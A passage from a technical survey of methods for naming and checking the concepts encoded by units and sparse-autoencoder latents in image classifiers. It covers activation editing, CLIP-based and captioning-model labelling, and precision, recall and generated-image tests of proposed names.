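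Augustin and colleagues examined a unit that was important for the class "fiddler crab". Photographs of these crabs on beaches couldn't show whether the unit responded to the crab or to the sand. When they raised the unit's activation, the image became sandier, and when they lowered it, the sand disappeared, while the crab barely changed. Changing the activation of another unit, for the class "prairie chicken", added and removed dry grass in the same way. In both cases, the classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly.

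These edits are better evidence for "sand" than the top images, but the mask limits what they can show. If the unit responded to both crabs and sand, an edit that protected the crab would reveal only the response to sand. The generator may also change several properties at once. Adding or removing sand also changes the colour and grain, so an analyst choosing between "sand" and "beige" would need another edit that changes only the colour.

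Augustin and colleagues also generated images to distinguish four units that all respond to water. Each unit responded strongly to the kind of water in its own image but not to the kinds in the other three, so "water" would be too broad a name for any of them.

Augustin and colleagues edited photographs of a fireboat and an alligator to raise the activation along a direction associated with the class "great white shark". The surface of the water changed, and the classifier predicted "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. A name such as "shark" might fit that direction's top images, but something about the water was enough to produce the prediction.

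### Drawing what a latent adds

Gu and colleagues change a latent inside the network and then turn the altered activations back into a picture. Let h be the activations of one patch, z_k the score of latent k and w_k its concept vector. The altered activations are

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k.

A γ of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the latent's contribution, and 2 doubles it. The researchers alter only the patches where the latent is most active, choosing enough to cover at least 80% of its total activation. A separately trained decoder then turns the altered activations into an image. They compare this image with one decoded from the unaltered activations, so that they don't mistake the decoder's own errors for the effect of the latent.

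For one latent in a dataset of bird photographs, the differences between the top and weak images suggested pale tail feathers. Pose, the prominence of the tail or flight could also have explained those differences. When Gu and colleagues increased the latent, the tail became whiter, which favours a name such as "white tail feathers" over names about flight or pose.

They also tested how much these pictures help in general. For each of 1,000 latents per dataset and network, they selected five pairs of photographs that were similar overall but had very different scores on the latent. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images, then picked the photograph it judged to have the higher score. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the model's accuracy for latents of the network DINOv3.

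| Evidence about the latent | NABirds (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and altered pictures | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and weak images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| Top images, weak images and altered pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

The altered pictures helped a little with the bird and car datasets, whose photographs closely resemble one another, but not with ImageNet. Adding weak images helped more in all three datasets, and they are much easier to obtain. Because a model did the judging, the results don't show whether people would benefit as much.

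An altered picture can also be misleading, because the alteration may not move the latent's score in the intended direction. When Gu and colleagues ran the altered pictures back through the network, the scores of latents for individual patches had moved as intended only 64.4% of the time. The rate was 87.0% for latents trained on the network's summary of the whole image, which the researchers changed indirectly through the patches.

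The failures may occur because the picture depends on the latent's concept vector, while its score depends on the encoder. The decoder may also draw the change inaccurately. An analyst should therefore check the score of an altered picture before basing a name on it.

### Changing a latent and watching the prediction

Stevens and colleagues alter the activations in much the same way but pass them to a classifier instead of drawing them. Their method has six steps.

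1. Run the activations x through the autoencoder to get the latent scores and the reconstruction x̂.
2. Record the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂.
3. Change the score of one latent.
4. Compute a new reconstruction, x̂′, from the changed scores.
5. Add the error back to get x′ = x̂′ + e.
6. Compare the outputs for x and x′.

Without the fifth step, the output could change merely because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the activations exactly.

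In one example, a classifier correctly identified a blue jay. The researchers selected its wing and found a latent whose top images suggested "blue feathers". When they reduced this latent, the prediction shifted to Clark's nutcracker, which they describe as a similar bird without the blue plumage.

The new prediction fits the name "blue feathers". But a blue jay also has a crest and a nutcracker doesn't, so the prediction alone would fit "crest" too. The latent's response to the wing counts against "crest". The analyst needs both pieces of evidence because a class label alone doesn't identify the property that changed.

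In a second example, Stevens and colleagues used a model that labels every part of a scene. They suppressed a latent for "sand" in all the patches. The model then labelled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed. This is more informative than a change in a single class label because it shows where the suppression had an effect. The researchers found the latents in both examples by hand, so the examples show that such tests can work but not how often they do.

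### What excites a vector and what the classifier uses

A classifier can depend on a property without using every vector that responds to it. Suppose vectors a and b both respond to sand, but the score for "fiddler crab" depends only on b. Adding sand to the photograph raises a, b and the class score, but setting a to zero leaves the score unchanged. "Sand" is still the right name for a. Ranking images by relevance would reveal that the classifier doesn't use a for this class, because a would have no relevance to the class on any image.

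*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* compares changing the photograph with changing the latent directly. The researcher chose eight latents by hand and used the top 50 patches for each. In one test, he blurred the area around each patch, or a random area of the same size in the same photograph. In another, he set the latent to zero at every position and left the photograph unchanged.

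| Change | Average drop in the score of the correct class | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the top patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random area | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the latent to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |

The areas that activated these latents clearly mattered to the classifier, but each latent on its own contributed very little. Blurring these areas changed 54% of the predictions for a latent that mostly responded to flap track fairings, the pods under an aircraft's wing, but only 4% for the latent whose top patches all came from Boeing 737s.

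Blurring an area removes everything in it, including details that many other latents respond to. It can also affect the classifier just because the image looks unusual, although the comparison with random areas partly controls for this. Setting one latent to zero is more precise, but it can underestimate the importance of a concept that several latents share. To find out whether the classifier relies specifically on flap track fairings, a researcher would have to suppress all the latents that respond to them at the same time, and compare the result with that for a photograph edited to remove only the fairings.

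## Having a model write the name

Naming 100,000 latents by hand could take one person more than 1,600 hours, but software can name thousands of concepts in minutes or hours. Some programs work from the same top images a person would see, so many of the problems with those images also affect the names. Others work from the concept vector, or start with a list of names and search for matching vectors.

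### Matching top images to a list of words

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. Training on images with captions pushed each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The dot product of an image's vector and a word's vector therefore indicates how well the word fits the image.

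CLIP-Dissect, the program by Oikarinen and Weng that called a stripe detector "zebra", uses these dot products to name units in three steps.

1. Calculate the dot product of every probe image with every word on a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Run the probe images through the classifier and record the unit's average activation on each one.
3. Choose the word whose fit across the images best matches the unit's activations.

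The same steps would work for a concept vector, with concept scores in place of activations. The program needs probe images and a word list, but no human annotations. It named the units in five layers of ResNet-50 in just under four minutes.

The names depend heavily on how the third step measures a match. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the output units of ResNet-50, whose correct names are the class names. Cosine similarity found the right name only 10% of the time, averaged over four sets of probe images, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. Their preferred measure was right 77% of the time. It considers only the 100 images with the highest activations and gives each word t a score of roughly

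log [P(t | top images) / P(t)].

P(t | top images) is the product of the probabilities that CLIP assigns to the word for each top image. P(t) is the average of this product over all the units in the layer, so dividing by it lowers the scores of words that fit many units. The full version also gives the lower-ranked images slightly less weight.

The table shows an invented example with three top images.

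| Word | Zebra | Striped shirt | Crossing | Product | Average for the layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 3 |
| Stripes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 15 |
| Zebra | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 10 |

"White" has the largest product, but "stripes" has the largest ratio and becomes the name. If fewer of the other units responded to zebras, the layer's average for "zebra" might be only 0.0002. The ratio for "zebra" would then be 25, and the program would name the unit "zebra". So the same top images can lead to different names, depending on what the rest of the layer responds to.

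CLIP-Dissect still has the main weakness of relying on top images, since images ranked below the hundredth cannot affect the name. It also compares words with whole images and ignores where in the image the unit is active. Oikarinen and Weng give the example of a unit that responds to white backgrounds, a pattern CLIP-Dissect missed completely.

The same problem arises when a program explains a single prediction. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, 2026) shows that an existing method, Text-To-Concept, explained a "cat" prediction with the word "cushions". Cushions took up much of the picture, but the explanation was supposed to identify what led to the prediction. Yamauchi's method finds the units that contributed to the prediction and emphasises their features before looking for matching text.

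One advantage of matching over having a person look at the images is that it can name things the probe dataset doesn't contain. CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, has no dogs or birds. Using it as the probe dataset, CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of 118 output units for dogs and the right species for 22 of 59 output units for birds. It identified two kinds of heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, which a person would not have labeled "heron". CLIP-Dissect can do this because it compares slight differences in how well each word fits the images, so the right word can score highest even if it fits all of them badly.

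Output units are an easy test because each has a known name. Using ImageNet's validation images, with its 1,000 class names as the word list, CLIP-Dissect named 95% of them correctly. For hidden units, two evaluators judged whether the name matched the ten top images. They rated 50 random units in each of five layers of two networks, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match, and the average was 0.655. In a larger study, crowdworkers rated the names 3.57 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.61 for words picked at random. In both studies, people judged only whether the name fitted the top images, so a name that was too narrow could still get full marks.

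### Comparing the concept vector with words

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, leave the top images out of the naming step. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the output of CLIP's image network. Image and text vectors share a space in CLIP, so they can compare each concept vector directly with the vectors of 20,000 common words. The name of latent k is the word v that maximises

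cos(w_k, T(v)),

where w_k is the latent's concept vector and T(v) is CLIP's text vector for the word.

This makes the name independent of which images rank highest in a probe dataset. The autoencoder's training images still matter, because they determine which vectors it finds. Rao and colleagues trained theirs on captioned web images and found few fine-grained concepts, such as the body parts of birds.

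The method has two drawbacks for someone who wants to explain an existing classifier. First, an ordinary classifier has no text network, so there are no word vectors to compare its concept vectors with. Someone would have to learn a translation into CLIP's space, which could introduce new errors. Second, a concept vector doesn't show when its latent switches on. In the example of feature absorption, the program would still name the latent "stripes", with no sign that it stays off for tigers.

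Rao and colleagues tested the names in a survey with 22 responses. They ranked the latents by how closely each concept vector matched its word and drew five at random from each of the high, middle and low parts of the ranking. For comparison, they added nine of CLIP's own output units, named with CLIP-Dissect. For each latent or unit, participants saw the name and twelve top images, four from each of three datasets. They rated on a five-point scale whether the images shared a concept a person could understand and whether the name described it accurately. They could answer "not applicable" to the second question if they saw no shared concept.

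Participants generally rated the latents as more consistent than the units, and the latents' names as more accurate. Consistency fell as the match between vector and word got weaker, and the latents with the weakest matches did poorly. Some latents had consistent images but inaccurate names. The survey can't show whether comparing vectors with words is a better way of naming than CLIP-Dissect, because the first method was used on latents and the second on units, and latents may be easier to name.

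The fall in consistency is useful because the program already calculates the match for every latent, and an analyst could use the match to decide which names to distrust. However, fifteen latents are too few to say what the cutoff should be.

### Captioning the top images

A list of common words can't contain every useful description. *ConceptScope* instead has OpenAI's GPT-4o write a short label for each latent. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 32,768 latents on CLIP and discarded those they thought unlikely to have a clear meaning, either because their score never exceeded 0.5 on any ImageNet training image or because they were active on too many images. This left 3,103 latents, about a tenth. For each one, the researchers gave GPT-4o the five top images with everything blacked out except the active areas, and asked it for the shared concept in two or three words.

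All the labels cost about seven dollars. One person spending a minute on each latent would have needed 52 hours. The labels can also be phrases, such as "knitted fringe" or "convertible cars", which are more specific than single words. But GPT-4o saw even less of each latent than a person looking at its top nine images would, and the masks could have hidden evidence against its first guess.

To check the labels, the researchers gave the same images and instructions to a second model, LLaVA-NeXT. They compared the two labels for each latent by the cosine similarity of their vectors in CLIP's text space, where identical labels score 1. The average was 0.754, and it was 0.862 in another text space, from OpenAI. The researchers regard this as strong agreement. In their examples, LLaVA-NeXT's "vehicles" scored 0.76 against GPT-4o's "convertible cars" in CLIP's text space, and its "textured" scored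 only 0.53 against "knitted fringe". Both pairs scored higher in OpenAI's text space, at 0.88 and 0.81.

An average pair is therefore about as similar as "vehicles" and "convertible cars". Those labels are compatible, but they imply very different scores for a photograph of a bus.

The 0.754 is also hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated labels would score. A result from Oikarinen and Weng suggests that they would score well above zero. They used Network Dissection, an older program that chooses labels from an annotated dataset, to name ImageNet's output units. The dataset didn't contain ImageNet's class names, so none of the program's labels could be exactly correct. The labels still had an average similarity of 0.69 to the correct names in the text space of a smaller version of CLIP. In a different text space, the average was only 0.30.

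Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a label fits the vector. Both models were given the same five images, so misleading images would mislead both. If a vector responds to pink and its top five images all show flamingos, two good captioning models will probably both write "flamingo" because flamingos are easy to recognise. Models trained on similar captions may also share tendencies, such as mentioning an animal before the background. Agreement mainly shows that the images have something obvious in common, as people's answers do in an intruder test.

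Disagreement between models is more informative. If one model writes "textured" and the other "knitted fringe", at least one label is a poor guide to the latent, and an analyst should look at more images.

### Which images a captioning model should see

A captioning model can work from images other than the highest-scoring ones. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 different selections of images from sets of synthetic faces, microscope images of tissue, and satellite images. They scored each label by how well a model could use it to predict which new images would activate the concept, on a scale where random guessing gets about 50%.

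Showing 24 images instead of one raised the score on all three datasets, from 48.2% to 60.9% for faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% for tissue, and from 63.4% to 69.7% for satellite images.

The most strongly activating images were a poor choice for the two real datasets. Labels based on them scored 63.6% for tissue and 65.0% for satellite images, compared with 69.9% and 71.2% for labels based on a random selection from roughly the upper half of the activating images. Meissen and colleagues mention a latent for tissue that has taken up little stain. It may respond most strongly to empty slides, which have almost no stain but aren't examples of the concept. The most strongly activating images are also less varied, which makes it harder to see what examples of the concept have in common. Strongly activating images worked well for the synthetic faces, which contain fewer such outliers.

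They also tested several kinds of contrasting images with low scores.

| Contrasting images | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Similar real images (the better of two versions) | 59.7% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Generated images that differ only in the concept | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Random images clearly helped for faces and satellite images, but the gain for tissue was too small to be reliable. Generated images did best for faces, where a program can add or remove a hat or glasses. It is much less clear what a satellite image of open water should look like without the water. Even for faces, random images did better than generated ones when the open model Qwen3-VL wrote the labels.

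The similar real images, which resemble hard negatives, led to worse labels than showing no contrasting images. Meissen and colleagues suggest that real images rarely differ in only one respect. A captioning model may then describe some other difference between the two sets. Hard negatives are probably more useful once someone has a candidate name and can choose images that would rule it out.

Captioning can work well when the vector is clean. The researchers also trained vectors on known attributes of the synthetic faces, and their procedure's labels for these vectors scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true attribute names.

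### Choosing the names before finding the vectors

Akash and colleagues choose the names first, so they don't have to name vectors afterwards. Their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), works on one class at a time and leaves the classifier unchanged.

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, proposes 25 short visual descriptions for the class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. A filter removes the class name, vague words and near-duplicates, and the language model proposes replacements.
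2. A program draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on each image, usually seven by seven. CLIP compares each circled image with each description, which gives a rough map of where the description fits.
3. The maps become a matrix S, with one row for each position in each image and one column for each description.
4. The classifier's activations at the same positions form a matrix Â. The method looks for non-negative concept vectors, the columns of W, such that

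Â ≈ SWᵀ.

Here the scores S stay fixed and the algorithm fits only the concept vectors W, whereas ordinary non-negative matrix factorisation fits both. Each column of S already has a description, so the matching column of W gets the same one. LAD then scores new images much as CRAFT does, from W and the classifier's activations, without using CLIP.

In an invented example with three positions, the classifier has one unit that responds to ears and one that responds to whiskers. CLIP's map for "pointy ears" is imprecise and gives the whiskers the same value as the ear.

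| Position | Ear unit | Whisker unit | CLIP: "pointy ears" | CLIP: "long whiskers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With both descriptions in the vocabulary, the best non-negative solution gives "pointy ears" the vector (6.3, 0) and "long whiskers" the vector (0, 13.3). Each name is matched to the right unit even though the map is imprecise, so the classifier's activations can correct some of CLIP's errors.

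If the language model hadn't proposed "long whiskers", the vector for "pointy ears" would be (6.3, 9.5), with more weight on the whisker unit than on the ear unit. On the same image, "pointy ears" would then score 0.19 at the ear and 0.44 at the whiskers. The method can't indicate that a description is missing, so it puts the activations that the missing description would have covered under other names.

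Akash and colleagues compared LAD with three methods that return unnamed vectors, using 500 ImageNet classes and the network ResNet34. FACE is a recent version of matrix factorisation that is also designed to preserve the classifier's predictions. The insertion score measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added back, and the deletion score measures how much it worsens as they are removed, so higher is better for both.

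| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | Yes |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | No |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | No |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | No |

LAD did best on insertion and second best on deletion, so restricting the search to named concepts reduced performance only slightly on these measures. FACE's higher deletion score suggests that it captures some evidence that the 25 descriptions leave out. Akash and colleagues explain that FACE can use any direction that affects the decision, including ones with no clear meaning. With 100 descriptions per class, LAD's deletion score rose to 0.956, but a person then has four times as many concepts to read.

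Akash and colleagues also let the algorithm choose S freely, as in ordinary factorisation. The deletion score fell from 0.902 to 0.507, so the maps do affect which vectors the method finds. But neither score measures whether the names are right. If someone swapped the names "maple neck" and "tuning pegs" for two vectors of the class "electric guitar", both scores would stay the same. The main support for the names comes from heatmaps that highlight the expected parts. The researchers report no test in which people checked the names.

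The heatmaps were less convincing in some settings. For photographs of skin lesions, the named areas were mostly around the edge of the lesion, although the interior matters more for the diagnosis, and the deletion score was only 0.418. With a vision transformer, "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head, and "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. The filter for visual descriptions should also have removed "cold blooded", since body temperature isn't visible.

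LAD saves a lot of work when an analyst wants to know how a classifier uses familiar parts and settings. Proposing the descriptions and making the maps takes about 20 seconds per class, or roughly three hours for 500 classes. Naming the same 12,500 concepts by hand would take one annotator about 208 hours. LAD is much weaker at finding unexpected features that a classifier uses. The language model proposes descriptions from the name of the class, without any information about the classifier's behavior, and would be unlikely to list a watermark as a feature of safes. An analyst would still need a method that finds vectors without names to discover the watermark.

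### Describing a blank image after adding the vector

A vision-language model contains an image encoder, which turns a picture into activations, and a language model, which uses the activations to answer questions about the picture. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, use this arrangement to name a latent without any top images. They feed the encoder a plain white image and change its activations at one layer from h to

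h′ = h + αw_k,

where w_k is the concept vector of latent k and α sets the strength of the change. They make the same change at every position and then ask the language model to describe the image. If it describes branches on a white image, the vector must have caused that description.

The researchers tried this on two models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, with autoencoders of 8,192 latents. Naming a latent this way is quick and needs no probe dataset. But the encoder must already be connected to a language model, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier isn't. The researchers also had to tune α on 500 latents.

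To compare names from different methods, Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw pictures from each name and measured how often a picture scored higher on the latent than a random ImageNet photograph.

| What the language model received | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| White image with the vector added | 67.5% | 65.5% |
| Five top images with heatmaps | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| The same five images with the vector added | 83.8% | 83.3% |

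Names from the white image scored above the 50% expected by chance, but clearly below names from the top images. Combining the two worked best. Adding random vectors of the same length to the white image gave much worse names, so the particular vector mattered. Names also improved steadily as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters.

The white image helps because it contains no objects that merely tend to appear alongside the concept. Ferrando and colleagues inspected the 300 latents for which the two methods differed most in how well the names matched the active areas. In 125 of these, the name from top images with heatmaps described an animal, while the name from the white image described a background. For example, the language model named one latent "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" from its top images, but described a dense cluster of thin branches with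 berries when given the white image. This share overstates how common the problem is, because the researchers picked the latents with the largest differences.

Blacking out the inactive areas of the top images reduced the number from 125 to 23 for Gemma 3, probably because it hid most of the animals. Adding the vector to images with heatmaps reduced it only to 116. The combined method had the best scores overall but kept most of this bias.

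When the names from the white image and the top images were similar, they also tended to score higher. This agreement is more informative than agreement between GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT because the two names come from different evidence. An animal that happens to appear in every top image can't affect the name generated from the white image.

Like the comparison with word vectors, this method describes the concept vector, not the conditions under which the latent activates. The language model also has to describe unusual activations, since a latent that normally responds to a small badge in one corner would now affect the entire image.

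### When no word fits

A program that picks the closest word always returns one, even if no word on the list is close. Oikarinen and Weng found a unit that CLIP-Dissect named "music", although neither human annotators nor another naming program could find a clear concept in its images. Rao and colleagues showed their participants a similar case, in which the word was "specified" and the images had nothing obvious in common. Captioning models can have the same problem if they are instructed to name a shared concept without the option to answer that there isn't one.

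One remedy is to reject weak matches. Oikarinen and Weng suggest a threshold for their matching score that would keep 77.8% of the units in ResNet-50. Names above it had an average human rating of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for names below it. Many of the rejected names would therefore have been at least partly right, and some that passed would still have been wrong.

The words on the list also determine how specific a name can be. Rao and colleagues found two latents both named "bridge", although the top images for one showed arch bridges and those for the other suspension bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each latent got the more specific name. When they removed "bridge" instead, the latents became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with prominent bridges of the matching kinds. Someone who saw only the word "lisbon" would probably think the latent responded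 to a place.

A longer list helps only if someone has thought of the right phrase. Some patterns take a sentence to describe, and others, such as the one around the liver and bile ducts in CT scans, have no accepted name even among specialists. A short name for such a pattern has to leave something out. It can still help people search through thousands of concepts, but the images should stay next to it. With the images in view, a person can reject the name "specified" within seconds when it appears above twelve unrelated photographs, and can tell apart two latents that are both named "bridge".

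## Testing a name before relying on it

A plausible name such as "stripes" needs a stricter test than looking at the top images. The name is in effect a prediction about which images will have high concept scores, so an analyst can check it on images that were not used to choose it.

### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest test gives each image two yes-or-no labels. The image is active if its concept score is above zero, and a person decides whether it fits the name. Three numbers then describe how well the name predicts whether an image is active.

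- Precision is the share of images fitting the name that are active. It is low if the name is too broad.
- Recall is the share of active images that fit the name. It is low if the name is too narrow.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is 1 only if both are 1, and it is low if either is low.

Some researchers treat the vector as a detector of the named thing, which swaps precision and recall. F1 is the same either way.

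The stripes vector from the earlier example is active on 2,000 of 50,000 images, and 60% of those 2,000 show stripes. Suppose the analyst also checks some inactive images and finds stripes in 20% of them. The table applies these percentages to a balanced test of 100 active and 100 inactive images, and to the whole probe dataset.

| | Balanced test | Whole probe dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Active, with stripes | 60 | 1,200 |
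| Active, without stripes | 40 | 800 |
| Inactive, with stripes | 20 | 9,600 |
| Inactive, without stripes | 80 | 38,400 |
| Precision | 60 / 80 = 0.75 | 1,200 / 10,800 = 0.11 |
| Recall | 60 / 100 = 0.60 | 1,200 / 2,000 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67 | 0.133 / 0.711 = 0.19 |

Recall stays the same because it depends only on the active images. Precision falls sharply because the probe dataset has 24 inactive images for every active one, so if even a modest share of the inactive images are striped, they far outnumber the 1,200 active ones. Only 11% of striped images activate the vector.

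In the balanced test, the F1 of 0.67 for "stripes" is no better than the name "photograph" would get. "Photograph" fits every image, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and its F1 is also 0.67. "Stripes" does better than "photograph" on the whole probe dataset, where "photograph" has a precision of 0.04 and an F1 of 0.08. Stripes clearly have something to do with this vector, since striped images are about five times as likely to be active as images without stripes, but the name is still a poor guide to which images will be active.

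A balanced test is useful if the analyst corrects for how rare active images are. Let r be the share of active images that fit the name, f the share of inactive images that fit it, and π the share of all images that are active. Then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)) = 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.192) = 0.11.

The correction is sensitive to f. If 20 of 100 inactive images show stripes, the true share could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, which puts precision between 8% and 16%. The problem is worse for better names. A precision of 90% would require stripes in no more than about 0.3% of inactive images. A share of 1% would lower precision to 71%, and a sample of 100 inactive images is too small to distinguish these two shares reliably. A more efficient test is to collect 100 images that fit the name, whatever their score, and count how many are active.

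### Photographs from a search engine

Typing the name into a search engine is an easy way to collect such images. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) did this for a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. The study examined 29 of the 64 units in the network's last hidden layer.

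The names came from concept induction, a form of logical search that uses image annotations instead of pixels. For each unit, a program searched about two million categories from Wikipedia for descriptions that fitted the images that activated the unit but not the images that didn't. For unit 5, the search produced 15 keywords, including "ceiling", "chair", "lamp" and "windowpane".

The researchers downloaded the first 200 Google images for each keyword, removed duplicates and ran the rest through the network. Eleven units were active on more than 90% of the images for their keywords, but ten were active on fewer than 1%.

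The high rates are weak evidence for the names, because the researchers didn't test any images unrelated to the keywords. A unit that was active on every image would also score 100%, and the researchers had chosen units that were active on more than half of the original photographs. That choice also makes the low rates hard to explain. The keywords may have been wrong, but the units may also have responded differently because the test used web images instead of photographs of whole scenes. Search results can also misrepresent a name. A search for "edifice", for example, returned pictures of a wristwatch model.

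*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024), a later paper from the same group, includes the missing comparison with other images. A unit named "Bathroom" was active on all the bathroom images but also on 44.1% of the others. A unit named "Living Room" was active on 78.0% of the living rooms and 67.5% of the other images, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the researchers had tested only living rooms, the name might have seemed accurate.

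Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tested whether a stricter definition of "active" would help. Besides counting every activation above zero, they tried thresholds of 20%, 40% and 60% of the unit's highest recorded activation. They measured how often units were active on images without the named thing, first with Google images and then with ADE20K scenes, for which crowdworkers had filled in missing annotations.

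| Activation required | No central reservation: Google | No central reservation: ADE20K | No buffet: Google | No buffet: ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 85.0% | 44.9% | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| Above 20% of maximum | 58.0% | 34.3% | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| Above 40% of maximum | 19.7% | 14.9% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Above 60% of maximum | 2.9% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms. It must also remove some images that do show a central reservation or a buffet, but the main tables give the rate for those images only at the lowest threshold (95.5% and 83.6%), so a reader can't tell whether the stricter definition improves the name's fit overall. The results also depend on the test images. For "buffet", the false-alarm rate at the 20% threshold doubled on ADE20K.

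The researchers interpret the 12.4% for "buffet" as the chance that a detection is wrong. That would be true only if buffets were very common. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and the unit passes the 20% threshold on all ten. It would also pass on 12.4% of the other 990, or about 123, so more than 90% of its detections would be wrong. This is the same mistake as treating the 0.75 from the balanced test as the precision for the whole probe dataset.

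The name "skyscraper" fit a combination of units better than a single unit. One unit with that name was active on 99.4% of skyscraper images, but also on 54.9% of other images. When the researchers required three such units to be active together, the rates fell to 95.4% and 29.1%.

### Images generated from the name

Many names are too unusual for a search engine to find matching images, so researchers have started to generate the test images. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) prompt a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, with the name. They then use two scores to compare how strongly a unit responds to the generated images and to a control set of ordinary photographs.

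The first is the AUC (area under the curve). Take every possible pair of one control image, with activation a, and one generated image, with activation b. The AUC is the share of pairs in which a < b, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what chance would give. The second is the mean activation difference,

MAD = (average of b − average of a) / standard deviation of a,

which shows how far the generated images raise the activation, compared with its normal variation.

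Kopf and colleagues checked their test before using it on names of unknown quality. They scored each output unit, whose correct name is its class name, once with that name and once with a random class name. For ResNet18, the average AUC was 0.98 with the right names and 0.47 with random ones, and the average MAD was 6.46 and −0.11, respectively. In four networks, generated images activated the output units slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the two distributions of activations overlapped heavily.

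These checks show that the test can reject a completely wrong name, but most names that an analyst has to worry about are nearly right. If a vector responds to anything pink, pictures generated from "flamingo" will activate it far more than ordinary photographs do, so "flamingo" will get an excellent score. A correct name can also score badly. A unit that responds to blue will also respond to blue things in the control photographs, which lowers the AUC for "blue".

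Sparse latents need extra care because most of their scores are exactly zero. Suppose that generated striped images activate the stripes vector 11% of the time and control images 4% of the time. In about 85% of pairs, both images score zero. The formula counts ties as zero, so the AUC would be about 0.11, far below chance, even though the vector activates more often on striped images. Counting each tie as half gives 0.54.

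Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, make the comparison harder by generating near misses. A language model finds a broader category for the name and lists five other members of that category. For "golden retriever", the category is "dog" and one near miss is the Pembroke corgi. The language model writes two pairs of captions for each near miss, and an image generator draws five pictures per caption, which gives 50 pictures of the named thing and 50 of near misses. As in CoSy, the score is the share of pairs of pictures in which the one showing the named thing activates the unit more.

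In the example, the unit belongs to a version of CLIP and its proposed name is "nfl team merchandise". One near miss is merchandise for a tennis team. The score was 0.984, meaning that the American football picture activated the unit more strongly in 2,460 of the 2,500 pairs. This is much stronger evidence for the name than a comparison with random photographs, which would contain hardly any sports merchandise.

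Near misses from the same category still leave some rival names untested. For "flamingo", a language model would probably suggest other birds, such as swans and herons. A vector for pink would score low on these birds, so "flamingo" would pass again. The analyst needs near misses that fit a rival name, such as a pink bucket for "pink". Hoang and colleagues also report that the language model sometimes chooses too broad a category or suggests things that overlap with the name, such as "rectangles" for "lines".

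Generated images reflect the generator's biases. If it always draws zebras when prompted for stripes, the test measures the response to zebras. The problem could be worse when the naming method also uses generated images, as *LINE* (2026) does, because the same bias could then affect both the name and its test. CoSy is still used to evaluate such methods. A few real photographs would be a useful check on any score from generated images.

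### Having a model predict the scores

The tests so far check whether whole images activate a vector. Chiaburu and colleagues test whether a name can be used to predict where in an image the vector is active and how strongly. They adapted the autointerpretability score, which other researchers had developed for language models, to sparse autoencoders for images.

1. Find the ten images with the highest average score for a latent, and divide each into a four-by-four grid.
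2. Have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe each of the 16 squares.
3. Give a language model the captions for five of the images, along with the latent's score on each square, rounded to a whole number from 0 to 10. Ask it what the latent responds to.
4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions for the other five top images and five random ones, without the scores. Ask it to predict the score of each of the 160 squares.
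5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real scores. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

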